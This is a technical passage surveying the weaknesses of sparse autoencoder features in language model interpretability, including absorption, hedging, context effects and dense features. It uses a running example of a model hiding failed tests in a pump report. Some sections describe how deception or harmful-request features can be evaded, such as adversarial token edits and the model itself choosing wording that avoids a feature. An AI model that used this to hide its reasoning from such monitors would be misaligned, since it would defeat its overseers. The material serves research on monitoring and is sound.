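Absorption requires a dictionary with room for both concepts. If there is room for only one, that concept's feature tends to mix in part of the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

One of their examples is an SAE with a single feature and two concepts at right angles. The general concept appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with the specific concept in 10%, and the rest contain neither. A feature that points exactly at the general concept leaves an average squared error of 0.10, because it misses the specific concept in 10% of inputs. Tilting the feature towards the specific concept, to about (0.96, 0.29), reduces the error to 0.07. Training therefore favours the tilted feature, although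 the untilted one is a better detector of the general concept.

If two concepts occur together less often than chance, the feature picks up a *negative* component of the missing concept, which can create a false zero. Suppose a deception feature's encoder has a component of −0.3 along "engineering data" because the training text contains few lies in test logs. In the pump report, where deception has strength 2 and engineering data has strength 3, the pre-activation is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. With a threshold of 1.5, the feature's activation is zero. In the spy novel, which has no engineering data, the same strength of deception gives a pre-activation of 2, so the feature is active.

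To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose the components that the new ones now represent. In one case, an older feature for links to page assets in general lost part of the concept of style-sheet links on web pages after a new feature came to represent it. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, so shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption increases hedging. It was still above zero at 65,536 features, the largest size tested.

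### Choosing how many features may be active

A dictionary with enough features still mixes concepts if its L0 is wrong. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic vectors from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present in each vector. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the correct directions. At an L0 of 18, many features were correct, but others were mixtures of concepts. At an L0 of 5, mixing affected every feature.

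Training favors the mixtures in that last case because they give a lower error. The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions limited to the same L0. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE at the correct answer and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that answer.

Nobody knows how many concepts a real model represents at each token, so the right L0 has to be estimated. Features that mix concepts overlap more with each other, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average overlap to estimate it. In dictionaries of 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few features also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100. The targets for Gemma Scope 2 are also below 200, but its models are different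 and may need different values.

The figure of 200 is rough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say their measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one. The first-letter experiments also point to lower values. Single-letter features did best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, while a rare letter such as "z" did best at the lowest L0 tested. One setting probably can't suit every feature, so an L0 that suits common concepts may be wrong for the concept an investigator cares about.

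### Concepts without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To look for a concept's feature, they gave the model a phrase that ended with the concept's name and took the five most active features. Claude wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any label specifically described the concept or part of it. This method can miss a feature that ranks below the top five or has a poor label, so 60% may be somewhat too low.

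Whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended largely on how often the concept occurred. The researchers checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. A dictionary with N live features was more likely than not to include a concept if it occurred at least about once per N tokens. That threshold is about one in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to be likely to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

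Deception in general is far too common for rarity to explain a missing feature. A more specific thought, such as "the buyer must not learn about the failed tests", might easily be too rare to have its own feature. The dictionary could still represent it through a combination of broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A search for a single feature with the right label would then fail, even though the active features together contain the information.

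### What the features leave out

Some of the missing information is in the reconstruction error. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that part of this error does not break down into linear directions. If so, adding more features of the same kind may never remove that part, even if a larger dictionary captures rare concepts that a smaller one misses.

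The model computes with the whole activation vector, so information in the reconstruction error can still affect its answer. Replacing the vector with its reconstruction removes that information and can change the model's output. Chanin and colleagues avoided this in their spelling experiments by adding the error back before they switched any feature off.

### Training that keeps the general feature active

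Matryoshka training removes much of the incentive for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues used it to train a dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five nested dictionaries. Training minimizes the sum of their five errors. Suppose the "starts with S" feature is among the first 2,048 and the "short" feature is not. If the general feature is zero on "short", the smallest dictionary has nothing to replace it with, so its error goes up.

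At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for ordinary BatchTopK. It also needed only one feature per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. But it explained 70% of the variance rather than 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

The improvement is visible in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinarily trained dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own feature, and the female-words feature no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a female-words feature that still responded to "Lily".

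Other tests support the approach. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries without such a hierarchy can be worse at isolating concepts. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs mostly did as well or better at larger sizes. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite poor reconstruction.

Hedging is the main drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. The innermost dictionaries are small, so their features mix in concepts that the dictionaries have no room to represent separately. Hedging adds some of a specific concept to what the feature for a general concept detects, and absorption subtracts it. The two effects can partly cancel if the inner dictionaries' errors are given less weight in training. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next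 larger one. The resulting SAE beat ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, but they show that a single weight cannot always balance hedging and absorption for every feature.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training also does not guarantee that the same features will appear in another run. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) presents a different remedy, which disrupts the patterns of words that occur together during training and reduced absorption in Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M.

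### When a zero is informative

A zero activation is evidence that a concept is absent only if the feature would probably have been active had the concept been present. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% chance that the model represented deception while writing the pump report, and the deception feature is active in 5% of cases without deception. If the feature is active in 95% of cases with deception, a zero lowers the chance to about 1%. If it is active in only half of those cases, a zero lowers the chance only to about 12%.

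A feature's silence should be judged by how sensitive the feature is on the kind of text being studied. The "starts with S" feature worked well overall but was zero on "short", and it would have stayed at zero even if the model had seen "short" a thousand times. Similarly, silence across a long transcript can be one systematic gap repeated at many tokens. The inactive deception features in the game that DeLeeuw and colleagues studied are therefore weak evidence that the models did not represent deception.

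An investigator can look for an absorbed concept among the active features. If v is the concept's direction, for example from a linear probe, each active feature contributes fᵢ(dᵢ · v) along it, which is the feature's activation times its overlap with v. An "exaggerated product claims" feature with an activation of 6 and an overlap of 0.3 with the deception direction contributes 1.8, even if the deception feature is zero. The overlap could also be interference, which is a reason to run a switching-off experiment like the one that settled the "short" case. A probe on the full activation vector is a useful second check because that vector includes the reconstruction error.

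A feature's silence is the most convincing evidence that a concept is absent when the feature has reliably activated on closely similar cases. If the deception feature was active in twenty out of twenty other test reports in which the model knowingly hid failures, its sensitivity for such reports is probably above 85%, and a zero in the next one is evidence against deception. If the investigator chose the feature by its label and has never seen it activate on a dishonest test report, the zero might only reflect a gap in the dictionary.

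## How the surrounding text changes a feature's activation

Suppose the invented pump report contains two false sentences in a row: "The pump performed reliably in every test" and "It held full pressure throughout". The deception feature has an activation of 8 on "reliably" and zero on every word of the second sentence, although the topic and the user's purpose are the same. A gap in the dictionary could explain the difference, but so could the way the model distributes information over a text. An SAE processes each token's activation vector separately, so it can detect only what that vector contains. The vector's contents vary with the token, the text before it and the layer.

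### What a token's vector contains

Before the first layer, the vector represents little more than the token itself. Attention then adds information from other positions, but only from earlier ones. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the vector for token i at layer l as

xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = g⁽ˡ⁾(x₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, x₂⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, xᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

where g is the layer's computation. Nothing after position i appears on the right-hand side, so the order of a prompt matters. If the user pastes the test log and then adds "the buyer mustn't find out about the failures", the instruction cannot affect any activation on the log. If the instruction comes first, it can, and a feature may then respond to a line of the log that it would otherwise ignore.

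Attention is also selective, so the vector at a word in the middle of a sentence may contain little of the sentence's meaning. Information about the whole sentence is often concentrated at the end. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses the vector at the full stop as a language model's representation of a sentence. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, appended the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and examined the vector at the last token. In a chat, the marker that opens the model's turn is also a reasonable place to look, because the model predicts the first word of its reply from the vector there. The deception feature in the pump report might be inactive on every word of the second sentence but active at its full stop.

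Some features need no context to activate. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that a token alone tends to activate a feature if the token's initial vector lies along the direction the feature detects. The paper also describes features that work mainly through attention, by changing which earlier tokens a position attends to or how strongly later positions attend to that position. A list of the words that activate such a feature may be little help in working out what it does.

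Context accounts for much of the vector at a typical token. *Priors in Time* found that up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector could be expressed using the vectors of the previous 500 tokens. The vectors also became more complex later in a text, varying along more dimensions. Standard SAEs don't adjust for this. A TopK SAE keeps the same number of features at token 5 and token 500, so it can drop the feature for a concept later in a transcript, even if the concept is as strong as before, because more concepts are present. The paper also proves that if an SAE is allowed too few features for the local complexity of the vectors but still reconstructs them well, it must assign different activations to some vectors that are very close together.

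### Measuring dependence on the token

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use two measures of how closely a feature is tied to particular tokens. The token concentration ratio is the share of its total activation that falls on the 30 tokens that activate it most. The normalised entropy describes how evenly the activation is spread over all tokens. If pₜ is the share on token t and there are n different tokens, it is

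H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ / log n

A feature that is active only on "wait" has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on 1,000 tokens has a concentration of 0.03 and an entropy of 1.

Ma and colleagues computed concentration and entropy for every layer of Gemma-3-4B, using mathematics problems with worked solutions. Features in the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in early or late layers. This fits a common view of transformers, in which early layers mostly process individual words and late layers prepare the next token. The texts were only 64 tokens long, so the measurements don't cover dependence on text from pages earlier.

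Many SAE features can activate from a single token alone, even in the later half of a model. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found this for 76% of the features in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The other 24% showed more interesting semantic behaviour.

Neither concentration nor entropy measures context dependence directly. A feature for words that start with S has low concentration because its activation is spread over thousands of tokens, but it doesn't depend on the surrounding text. A feature that activates only on "bank", and only when the text is about rivers, has a concentration of 1, even though its activation on that word depends entirely on context.

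### Splitting the variance

A better measure for such cases compares different occurrences of the same token. The variance of a feature's activation f splits exactly into two parts:

Var(f) = Var(average f for each token) + average of Var(f within each token)

A feature's activation can be split into the part predictable from the token alone and the part that varies among occurrences of the same token. That variation must come from the token's context, including its position.

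Suppose a feature's activations are 4, 4, 0 and 0 on four occurrences of "wait", and 0 on each of four occurrences of "the". Its average activation is 2 on "wait", 0 on "the" and 1 overall.

- **Total:** The squared distances from the overall average are 9 for each of the two 4s and 1 for each of the six zeros, which gives 24.
- **Token:** Replacing every activation with its token's average leaves eight values that each differ from 1 by 1, which gives 8.
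- **Context:** Each activation on "wait" differs from that token's average by 2, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. The activations on "the" don't vary.

The token therefore accounts for 8/24, or one third, of the variance, and context accounts for two thirds. By the earlier measures, this feature is completely tied to its token, with a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. Both descriptions are correct because the feature is active only on "wait", but it responds to only half of the occurrences, and which ones it responds to depends on the earlier text.

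The token's share of the variance depends on the sample. If "the" occurs 96 times instead of four, still with zero activation each time, the share rises from 33% to 49%, although the feature behaves as before. Tokens that occur only once are a bigger problem, because they can't show variation across contexts, so all their variance is attributed to the token. Features can be compared fairly only on the same texts, with several occurrences of each token.

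### Changing the earlier text

The variance split does not show which part of the context matters. To find out, a researcher can keep a token fixed and shorten the text before it. If the deception feature is still at 8 on "reliably" when only the current sentence remains, the user's instruction isn't needed to activate it. If the activation falls to zero, something in the deleted text was needed. Deleting text also changes the token's position, so a useful second check is to replace the text with unrelated text of the same length.

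In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) ran a similar large experiment with 1,000 English prompts and 27 public SAEs for eight language models. They either left the request intact and added irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper, or made small changes to its punctuation or wording. They compared activations at the same token before and after each edit, and counted only large differences that recurred in the same direction across several versions of the prompt.

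In all 27 SAEs, irrelevant context and wrappers changed activations more than the small edits did. Averaged over the SAEs, this held for each of the 1,000 prompts. The changes were also systematic. When Mei and Ma tested versions they had not used to choose the features, the chosen features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for random features from the same candidate pool.

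A shift like this isn't necessarily an SAE error, since an irrelevant sentence does change what the model represents. But it can mislead someone who relies on the features. Mei and Ma trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from SAE activations in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added text and edits changed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the model and the type of change. Resetting about 20 features to their original values inside the classifier corrected roughly 72% of the resulting errors. Comparing two transcripts can produce similar errors if only one has a system prompt.

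### Paraphrases

When a paraphrase preserves a text's meaning, many active features stay the same and many others change. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) had a model rewrite 300 sentences from news, children's and travel texts, and native speakers checked the results. He compared the features active at the last token in Gemma-3-27B using the Jaccard index, the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in either. The index averaged 0.63 for English sentences and their English paraphrases. If each text activates 15 features, they share 11 or 12.

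An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase still had an index of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences in the two languages. So some features respond to meaning even when the wording and alphabet change completely. But when Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, they failed to activate on the English paraphrase 14.8% of the time at layer 16 and 7.3% at layer 53. Other features with similar labels may well do worse, because these were selected for being active in both languages.

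Features that are only just active are the most likely to drop out when a text is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase, using TopK SAEs for GPT-2. In the group of activations closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest above it. One feature, ranked last of the 128 active features and 0.022 above the cutoff, fell to rank 155 after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

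Paraphrasing affected rare features most. With k = 32, features that were active between 0.5% and 5% of the time stayed active in about 65% of paraphrases. With k = 128, they stayed active in about 50%, even though reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. Some of the decline at the larger k may occur because it admits weaker activations, which count as losses when they disappear. Still, the decline is a reason for caution about raising L0, which other evidence suggests is too low in many public SAEs.

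These survival rates may not apply to activations at single tokens, because Huang and colleagues averaged the vectors over each text before applying the SAE. The rates also vary a lot between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features survived 93% to 99% of paraphrases. A new training penalty that discourages features from falling below the cutoff raised the survival rate in GPT-2 from 47% to 56% on new texts, but didn't help in Gemma-2-9B.

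### Adversarial edits

Deliberate edits can hide a feature much more effectively than ordinary paraphrases. Li and colleagues used an automated search to find a single token to replace or add. In Gemma-2-9B, one such edit typically left an overlap of only 20% to 30% between the most active features before and after. When the researchers targeted individual features, they could switch off about 90% of them. Other edits nearly doubled the overlap between a text's features and those of an unrelated text, so that a harmful request's features looked more like those of a harmless one.

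The language model's own state changed much less. Linear probes for broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful or a news headline was about business, missed at most 4.5 percentage points more cases after the edits. This suggests the SAE encoder greatly amplified small changes in the vector. However, the probes tested only one broad property per dataset, so the edits may have changed other details of the meaning.

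Li and colleagues also tried replacing one word with a synonym, without searching for a harmful choice. The overlap fell by roughly 30%, but none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. The features they tracked for switching off were those with the highest activations. Together with the results from Huang and colleagues, this suggests that the strongest features usually stay active after innocent rewording, while weaker ones switch on and off. If the threshold is 1.5, an activation of 8 on the deception feature is therefore more likely to stay above it after a synonym replacement than an activation of 1.6. Either activation could be suppressed if the writer, which could be the model itself, can search for wording that avoids the feature.

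### Text unlike the training text

An SAE learns its directions and thresholds from a particular collection of text, often general web text. People then apply it to chats with turn markers, logs of an agent's tool calls, or long reasoning traces. A pattern that appears on every line of an agent's log may have been too rare in the training text to get a feature. The encoder then represents it with features for other things, which can appear active even when the concepts they usually represent are absent. A threshold that separates signal from interference in web text may also be too high or too low for logs, where different concepts occur together.

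Karne's results for Serbian come close to a measurement of this problem. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other without loss. In the web text that dominates training data, Serbian is far rarer than Russian, which is far rarer than English, and Cyrillic is probably the less common of the two Serbian alphabets. The selected features missed more of the content the rarer the form was:

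| Form of the same content | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 10.1% |
| Russian original | 15.3% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 22.2% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 26.1% |

The gap between the two alphabets grew with depth. At layer 16, the features missed both versions almost equally often, but at layer 53 they missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the other. Meaning cannot explain the gap, since the versions differ only in alphabet.

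The comparison has limits as evidence about SAE training. Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, which gives those languages an advantage over Serbian. The language model has also seen less Serbian, so its vectors may represent the content less clearly, and a better SAE wouldn't fix that. This second problem may not arise with agent logs, because a model trained extensively as an agent may represent tool calls very well even when an SAE trained on web text represents them badly.

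The obvious remedy is to train the SAE on the kind of text it will be used to analyze. For a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, Ma and colleagues used an SAE trained on chats and reasoning traces. If no such SAE exists, an investigator can at least compare the available SAE's reconstruction error and number of active features on the logs with those on ordinary text. A much larger error on the logs would mean that the features describe the model's state there less completely.

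### Autoencoders that use the order of the text

Standard SAE training treats each token's vector as a separate example, although neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) change the training objective to use this shared context. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and require these to reconstruct the vector reasonably well on their own, as in Matryoshka training. An additional loss is lower when the high-level activations at a token resemble those at the previous token more than those from other texts. The remaining features can change freely from token to token.

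In Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE's high-level features changed less abruptly than the corresponding part of a Matryoshka SAE. They scored 0.10, and the Matryoshka features 0.15, on a measure that compares the largest jump in each feature with the jump in the model's vector. The difference almost disappeared over the whole dictionary. Probes on the temporal SAE's features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. Reconstruction was about as good as in the other designs.

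Smoother activations are easier to read over a long transcript but harder to attribute to one sentence. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, some features stayed active after the topic had changed. They suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context. The training objective, which rewards similar activations at neighbouring tokens, could also contribute. Either way, a deception feature trained this way may be active on a sentence because of text several sentences earlier.

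*Priors in Time* separates old information from new explicitly. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention over the earlier tokens to predict part of the current vector, and applies a sparse autoencoder to what remains:

vector ≈ part predictable from context + new part

The researchers tested it on Gemma-2-2B. They split the model's activations into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how closely each method's output matched the pattern of similarities between tokens in each component, with 1 meaning the same pattern. For the slow component, the predictable part scored 0.75 and standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37. Standard SAEs were closer to the fast component, at 0.54. In 50 synthetic stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event, while standard SAE features generally showed little similarity between any two tokens. In a separate analysis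 of simple stories from an existing dataset, standard SAEs tended to group tokens by word, for example putting every "and" together.

The method also did better on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The predictable part reflected the correct reading, whereas standard SAE features reflected the misleading one. So a standard SAE can miss an interpretation that the model's vectors contain. But no sparsity penalty applies to the predictable part, so it is harder to read as a short list of labelled features. The new part is sparse and suits ordinary labelling, but it leaves out what the context already implied, such as an intention the user stated a page earlier.

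*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) objects that temporal SAEs still learn to reproduce the states of individual tokens, and proposes training on longer chunks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, encode whole steps of written reasoning. Their encoder takes the current step and the earlier ones and produces a single sparse vector. A decoder then reconstructs the current step from the earlier steps and this vector. Because the decoder already has the context, the vector needs to contain only what the current step adds.

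They trained classifiers on these vectors and on ordinary token-level SAE features. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the step-level features predicted whether a step was correct with 79% to 81% accuracy, compared with 74% for the better token-level method and 70% for a naive baseline. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the token-level method was slightly more accurate, at 86.9% compared with 86.2% for the better step-level version. The step-level features were far better at predicting a step's length and first word, unsurprisingly, because the decoder needs both to write the step.

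Yang and colleagues conclude that language models at least partly know whether a step is correct while they are writing it. Their experiment is weak evidence for this because the encoder's input includes the finished step. The encoder is also a separate model, built from a small version of Qwen or Llama and trained on reasoning steps from existing datasets. Its features describe a written step in context, so they cannot show reasoning that the model under investigation did not write down.

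## Weak and widespread activation as noise

An activation of 8 on a feature labeled "deception" is hard to interpret without knowing how often the feature reaches 8 on text unrelated to deception. Features have some background activation, meaning weak or widespread activity on text that doesn't fit their label, and it can appear at any of the thousands of tokens in a long transcript.

### Many weak activations and few strong ones

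Most features are inactive on nearly every token. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists one for Arabic text that is active on 0.007% of tokens, or about one in 14,000. When a feature is active, the activation is usually weak and only rarely strong. Most labels are based on examples of strong activation.

Templeton and colleagues checked whether the label also fits the pile. They chose four features with simple labels (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure) and drew roughly 1,000 activations of each from the text used to train the SAE. Another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, graded how well the label fitted each one:

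| Grade | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating text, or related to what is near it |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating text |

Strong activations all fitted their labels well, but weaker activations received lower grades. For example, the transit feature activated weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, which are not about transit but are loosely related to tunnels.

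The researchers suggest several reasons for the decline. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE might separate features badly, or overlapping directions might interfere. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in weak activations. A weak activation of a "deception" feature could therefore mean that the model has low confidence that deception is present, that some related concept is present, or nothing at all, and an investigator can't tell which from the grades. The four features were also much easier to grade than "deception" would be.

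Because weak activations are so numerous, they can dominate any count. Suppose a deception feature is active on 10,000 of a million tokens, with these invented figures:

| Activation | Active tokens | Share that fit the label | Tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 9,000 | 10% | 900 |
| 2 to 5 | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Above 5 | 100 | 95% | 95 |

The label fits only 1,445 of the 10,000 active tokens (14%), although someone who browses the strongest examples will conclude that the feature is excellent. Ignoring activations below 5 raises that share to 95% but discards 93% of the tokens that the label fits.

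Templeton and colleagues found that rounding weak activations to zero could improve specificity at the low end without adding much reconstruction error. They are not very worried about weak activations, since the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is reasonable for a single feature, because doubling its activation doubles what it adds to the vector. Activation size is a poorer guide to effect on behaviour when comparing different features, as the Sacramento example showed.

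### Where the background comes from

The most basic source of noise is interference from other features. If a model's activation vectors have 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√2,500, or 0.02, and the overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative. If 100 other features are active at strength 5, each raises or lowers the deception feature's reading by about 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. These contributions partly cancel, so their total is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1.

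If the total follows a bell curve, interference alone pushes the reading above 1.5 on about 7% of tokens, above 3.7 on about one token in 10,000, and practically never as high as 8. This may partly explain why strong activations fit their labels better.

Real interference is less random than this. An encoder can learn to cancel some of it, and feature directions are not scattered evenly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) compared each feature's direction in Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries with its nearest neighbour. The overlaps were substantially larger than they would be for random directions, although few pairs were nearly identical. If a deception feature's nearest neighbour is a secrecy feature, the interference will occur mostly in texts about secrets, where an investigator is most likely to mistake it for evidence of deception.

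One check uses all of a token's activations together. If feature directions were exactly perpendicular and had length one, the sum of the squared activations would equal the squared length of the vector they rebuild, by Pythagoras' theorem. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies et al., 2025) uses an approximate version for nearly perpendicular directions. It estimates from the length of the model's own vector how large the activations should be in total, and so whether an SAE is over- or under-activated on that input. The total can't identify which feature is spurious, but when it is far too high, that token's activations are poor evidence for a conclusion.

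Features that mix several concepts produce a different kind of noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected ordinary activation vectors onto the feature directions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. If a direction represents one rare concept, the projection should be near zero on almost any text. At an L0 of 200, most projections were close to zero. At 10 and 2,000, they spread much more widely on both sides of zero, as expected if the features had absorbed pieces of other concepts. At 750, the spread was even narrower than at 200, but there was also a cluster of large projections. The researchers suspect that this L0 was too high for some features and too low for others.

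Background from a mixed feature is consistent, unlike random interference. If the deception feature has a component of 0.3 along sales language, then sales language at strength 6 gives it a pre-activation of 1.8 even when no deception is present. With a threshold of 1.5, the feature will keep activating on sales brochures, and averaging over more of them won't remove the error. The concepts don't have to be closely linked for a feature to mix them. In one of the toy experiments on hedging by Chanin and colleagues, the second concept was present 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time when it was absent. The feature still mixed them unless the L1 penalty was strong.

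The topic of a text is a third source of weak, widespread activation, and in this case the feature may be working correctly. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. One feature for topics related to coffee was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa", but not in "zebras from Africa". The model carries the topic forward, so the feature activates on words that are unrelated to coffee by themselves. Similarly, the deception feature could stay at 2 for hundreds of tokens in the summary of a spy novel. It would be a mistake to count those tokens as hundreds of separate signs of deception, because they all reflect the same fact about the subject of the text.

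### Features that are active almost everywhere

Ronge and colleagues found several features in the Llama dictionaries that were active on more than 90% of tokens. One, with a label about climate change and its impacts, was active on 97%. Another, labelled "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings", was active on 94%. An investigator who searched the labels for "oversight" to see whether a model was thinking about being monitored would find this feature active in practically every transcript.

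Researchers usually call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They disagree about whether dense features reflect something in the language model or are artefacts of SAE training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features come from the model's activations. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and zeroed out the part of every activation vector that lay in the space spanned by its dense features. A new SAE trained on the altered vectors learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. The result held for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 features, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features. So something in the model's activations produces them.

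The dense features also tended to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense if the model uses a single line to represent a quantity that can go up or down. SAE activations can't be negative, so the SAE needs one feature for each direction.

Sun and colleagues identified what some of these features track. Some follow the token's position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the" and "in". At layer 25, a fifth of all dense features (21) raise or lower the chance of next tokens that start with a particular letter. One pair at that layer closely follows the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. These features are not random, but few of them track anything that someone checking a transcript for deception would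 look for.

A group of features in the middle layers is more troublesome because they seem to have no fixed meaning. One pair in layer 12 switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards one side of such pairs and asked a second model which side's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the second model could not tell in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The pairs may mark whichever idea is current, in which case a label written from one set of passages would be wrong for the next.

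The argument that dense features are artefacts starts with the sparsity penalty, which does little to discourage a dense feature that helps with reconstruction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that an L0 penalty controls only the average number of features active per token. In a dictionary of 1,000 features, an L0 of 10 could mean that every feature is active on 1% of tokens, or that five features are active on every token and an average of five of the other 995 are active alongside them.

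They added a penalty that grows with the square of each feature's activation frequency and trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B. Features active on more than about 10% of tokens largely disappeared, and reconstruction became modestly worse. McDougall and colleagues later used an aggressive version of the penalty for Gemma Scope 2 and removed all of these high-frequency features.

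Smith and colleagues note that removing dense features with a different penalty doesn't show that the features were meaningless. They might represent real directions that nobody has interpreted. The new penalty might also just split one uninterpretable feature into several that each activate less often. For the same reason, the lack of dense features in Gemma Scope 2 isn't evidence that the Gemma 3 models lack dense signals.

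The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that dense features span much the same space when training starts from a different random seed, but the individual features change. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the features whose removal changes the model most also differ between training runs. These features often just rebuild the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. Handling that component separately made the top-ranked features more reproducible in the affected models.

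The dense signal is probably real, but how a particular SAE divides it into features is partly arbitrary, so an investigator should put little weight on the label of one dense feature. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features they found, and think some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Reducing a transcript to one number

An agent's log can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so anyone who compares many transcripts has to summarise each feature's activations. The usual choices are the maximum, the mean and the share of tokens above some cut. Here are four invented transcripts, with a cut of 4:

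| Transcript | Tokens | Deception feature | Maximum | Mean | Share above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump report | 1,000 | 8 on five tokens | 8 | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| Spy-novel summary | 1,000 | 2 on 500 tokens | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Long agent log | 20,000 | 8 on five tokens | 8 | 0.002 | 0.025% |
| Recipe | 1,000 | 100 on the first token | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

The spy-novel summary has by far the highest mean activation, because a weak signal on half the text raises the mean more than a strong one in a single sentence. The five strong tokens in the agent log barely affect its mean, which is a serious fault if a model needs only one sentence to mislead someone. The share of tokens above a threshold has the same problem with long texts. It also doesn't reflect how far activations exceed the threshold, or count any that fall just below it.

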